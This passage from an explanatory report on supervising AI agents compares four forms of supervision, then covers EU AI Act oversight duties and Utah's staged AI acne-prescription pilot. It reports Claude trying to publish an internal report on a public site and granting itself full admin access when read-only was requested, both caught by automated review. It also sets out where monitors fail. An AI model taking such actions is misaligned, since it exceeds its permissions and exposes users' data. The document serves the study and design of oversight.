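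In each of these cases, people can keep the ability to stop the agent. Auto mode still blocks actions, and it returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. A simulation limits what the agent can affect, and its operators can switch the simulation off. In *Teammates Instead of Tools*, an experiment with simulated missions, people identified more targets correctly when an agent acted with their consent, or acted unless they vetoed it, than when they worked manually.

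Mitchell and colleagues report that some researchers think building fully autonomous agents would help explain human intelligence, while others hope strong AI could counterbalance human error and irrationality. Supporters of artificial general intelligence also say it could help with problems such as climate change and hunger. Mitchell and colleagues reply that developers could pursue such systems and still leave people some control.

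Their claim about benefits is therefore convincing if "fully autonomous" means free of all human constraints. But it fails under the definition in their table, because agents that write and run their own code have plainly been useful. Software development is the work people now delegate to them most.

### Forms of supervision compared

People can keep some control over an agent by approving its actions beforehand, monitoring them as they happen, or using software to review them. Developers can also restrict what the agent is able to do.

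| Form of supervision | What it catches best | What it tends to miss | With the expense agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval (human in the loop) | Errors that only the user can recognise, if requests are rare | A dangerous request among many routine ones; effects that the request does not show | The employee knows that the second hotel guest was a relative |
| Monitoring (human on the loop) | Patterns that build up over time | Fast, irreversible actions; anything that happens while nobody is watching | A clerk notices forty copies of one claim |
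| Automated review | Recognisably destructive or unauthorised actions, at any hour | Harm that looks like ordinary work; facts that it has no access to | Software blocks an attempt to delete old claims |
| Fixed limits on permissions | Any action outside the limits, even if an attacker has deceived the model | Mistakes made with permitted tools; limits that are too wide | The agent's account cannot change bank details |

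Only fixed limits work regardless of what the model or the user believes. If the agent had no confidential data, Willison's malicious package could run and still steal nothing of value. Limits also make an agent less useful. For example, an expense agent without access to the mailbox can't leak emails, but it does its job less well.

Automated review suits agents that need broad access. In one case at Anthropic, after a report failed to upload to an internal drive, Claude tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. Auto mode blocked this and prompted the user for a decision. In another, someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data, and it chose a role with full administrative control. Auto mode detected the mismatch. A tired reviewer could easily have approved either action, since each was a plausible way to finish the task.

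However, auto mode can't determine that the second hotel guest was the employee's sister, which only the employee knows. Approval therefore works best for questions that depend on the user's own knowledge, and poorly for technical commands whose effects the user would have to research.

A company can combine all four. It would first remove permissions the agent doesn't need, then have software check the remaining actions. People would approve only the few actions that are costly or hard to undo, and someone would look through the logs for patterns. The order matters because each step leaves less for the next. If people review every action first, they face the conditions in which Anthropic's testers did worst.

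### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act requires more than an approval button for high-risk AI systems. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. This oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand what it can and can't do, monitor it for malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

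The EU AI Act does not generally require a person to approve each action. Oversight measures must suit the risks, the context and the system's level of autonomy, so monitoring may be enough for one system, while another may need prior approval. For certain systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions in areas such as law enforcement and border control.

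Under Article 14, overseers should also remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Awareness may not be enough, since most programmers know that an agent can run a harmful command, yet 86% of Anthropic's testers approved one. A provider could make a stronger case that its oversight works by inserting harmless test errors, as Anthropic did, and reporting how many the reviewers caught, though the Act does not require this.

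The rules cover only high-risk uses. An ordinary expense agent would probably fall outside them, while an agent that ranks job applicants would normally be covered. They also do not apply yet. According to Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, a new regulation postponed the deadline for the eight listed categories of high-risk use by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, but left the duty of human oversight unchanged. High-risk AI built into products that other EU safety laws already regulate has a new deadline of August 2028. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, also lists 2028 as the year the Act is expected to take full effect.

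Critics disagree about what the delay achieved. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), the legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems. She also argues that the changes are mostly cosmetic and only gave the EU more time. That time could help improve human oversight if regulators used it to find out which arrangements work.

### Utah's acne prescriptions

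A pilot program in Utah loosens supervision in stages and specifies the evidence needed for each step. On 5 October 2026, Nolla Health began using AI to prescribe acne treatments without a doctor's visit. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, reports that the service starts at $4.99 a month. Patients fill in a questionnaire and scan their face from five angles, and within 10 to 15 minutes the system produces a treatment plan, with a prescription if appropriate.

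ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) and the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* set out how physicians supervise it:

| Stage | Patients | Minimum length | What physicians review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The first 100 | Four weeks | Two physicians independently approve every prescription before it goes out |
| 2 | Up to 500 | Eight weeks | One physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly |
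| 3 | Later patients | None stated | A monthly sample of at least 10%, plus every escalation or side effect |

To move to the next stage, the company needs at least 95% agreement between the AI and the physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state. The system must also never have missed a "hard stop", a rule that forces it to block a patient or pass the case to a person. Even on the shortest timetable, the third stage cannot begin before 28 December 2026.

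In the first stage, physicians are in the loop. From the second stage on, the AI acts before anyone checks, which moves it from Scope 2 to Scope 3 under AWS's approval test. At every stage, its permissions are limited to low-risk treatments that patients apply to the skin, excluding controlled substances. Hard stops exclude children, people who are pregnant or breastfeeding, and severe cases. A missed error in the third stage should therefore do limited harm, even though humans check far fewer prescriptions.

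Rare harms could go unnoticed until the service has many more users than the thresholds require. If the true rate of serious harm were 3%, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing none in 100 patients. With 500 patients, the chance would be the same if the rate were about 0.6%. KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* quotes the company's chief medical adviser, Zaid Fadul, as saying that the company had tested more than 10,000 cases beforehand. Those tests may have found many errors, but they could not show how real patients would react to treatment.

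Agreement with physicians is also an imperfect measure of safety. The physicians judge a prescription that the AI has already written, and may go along with it even if they would have chosen something else themselves. Two independent reviewers reduce this problem but don't remove it, since both start from the same suggestion. A stricter test would have physicians decide on a treatment before they see the AI's choice.

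The monthly sample is better at finding common faults than rare ones. If 10 prescriptions in a month are faulty, a random 10% sample has about a 65% chance of including at least one of them. If only one is faulty, the chance is 10%. The rule that physicians review every side effect helps by directing attention to patients who report a problem.

An earlier Utah pilot, in which AI from the company Doctronic renews existing prescriptions for chronic conditions, shows how the details of a stage can matter. Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program* reports that the state's medical licensing board sent a letter in April 2026 strongly recommending that the pilot be suspended. Eleven of the board's 14 members signed it, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's reply the next day, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026).

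The state let the pilot continue but changed its terms. Originally, Doctronic could qualify for lighter supervision after 250 prescriptions in total. Now it needs 250 within each group of medications, and the state must approve the lighter supervision. The new rule is sensible because a good record with blood pressure tablets is weak evidence of how the system handles antidepressants. Similarly, if a company wanted to relax supervision of its expense agent, processing hundreds of taxi receipts correctly would be poor evidence that the agent can handle a disputed hotel bill.

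Under Utah's staged approach, the AI can also lose independence it has gained. Companies must report a critical system failure, a data breach or a severe adverse event within 24 hours, and physicians then go back to reviewing every prescription. The state says companies must treat handing a case to a person as the system working correctly, and that it writes the agreements so companies gain nothing by handing over fewer cases.
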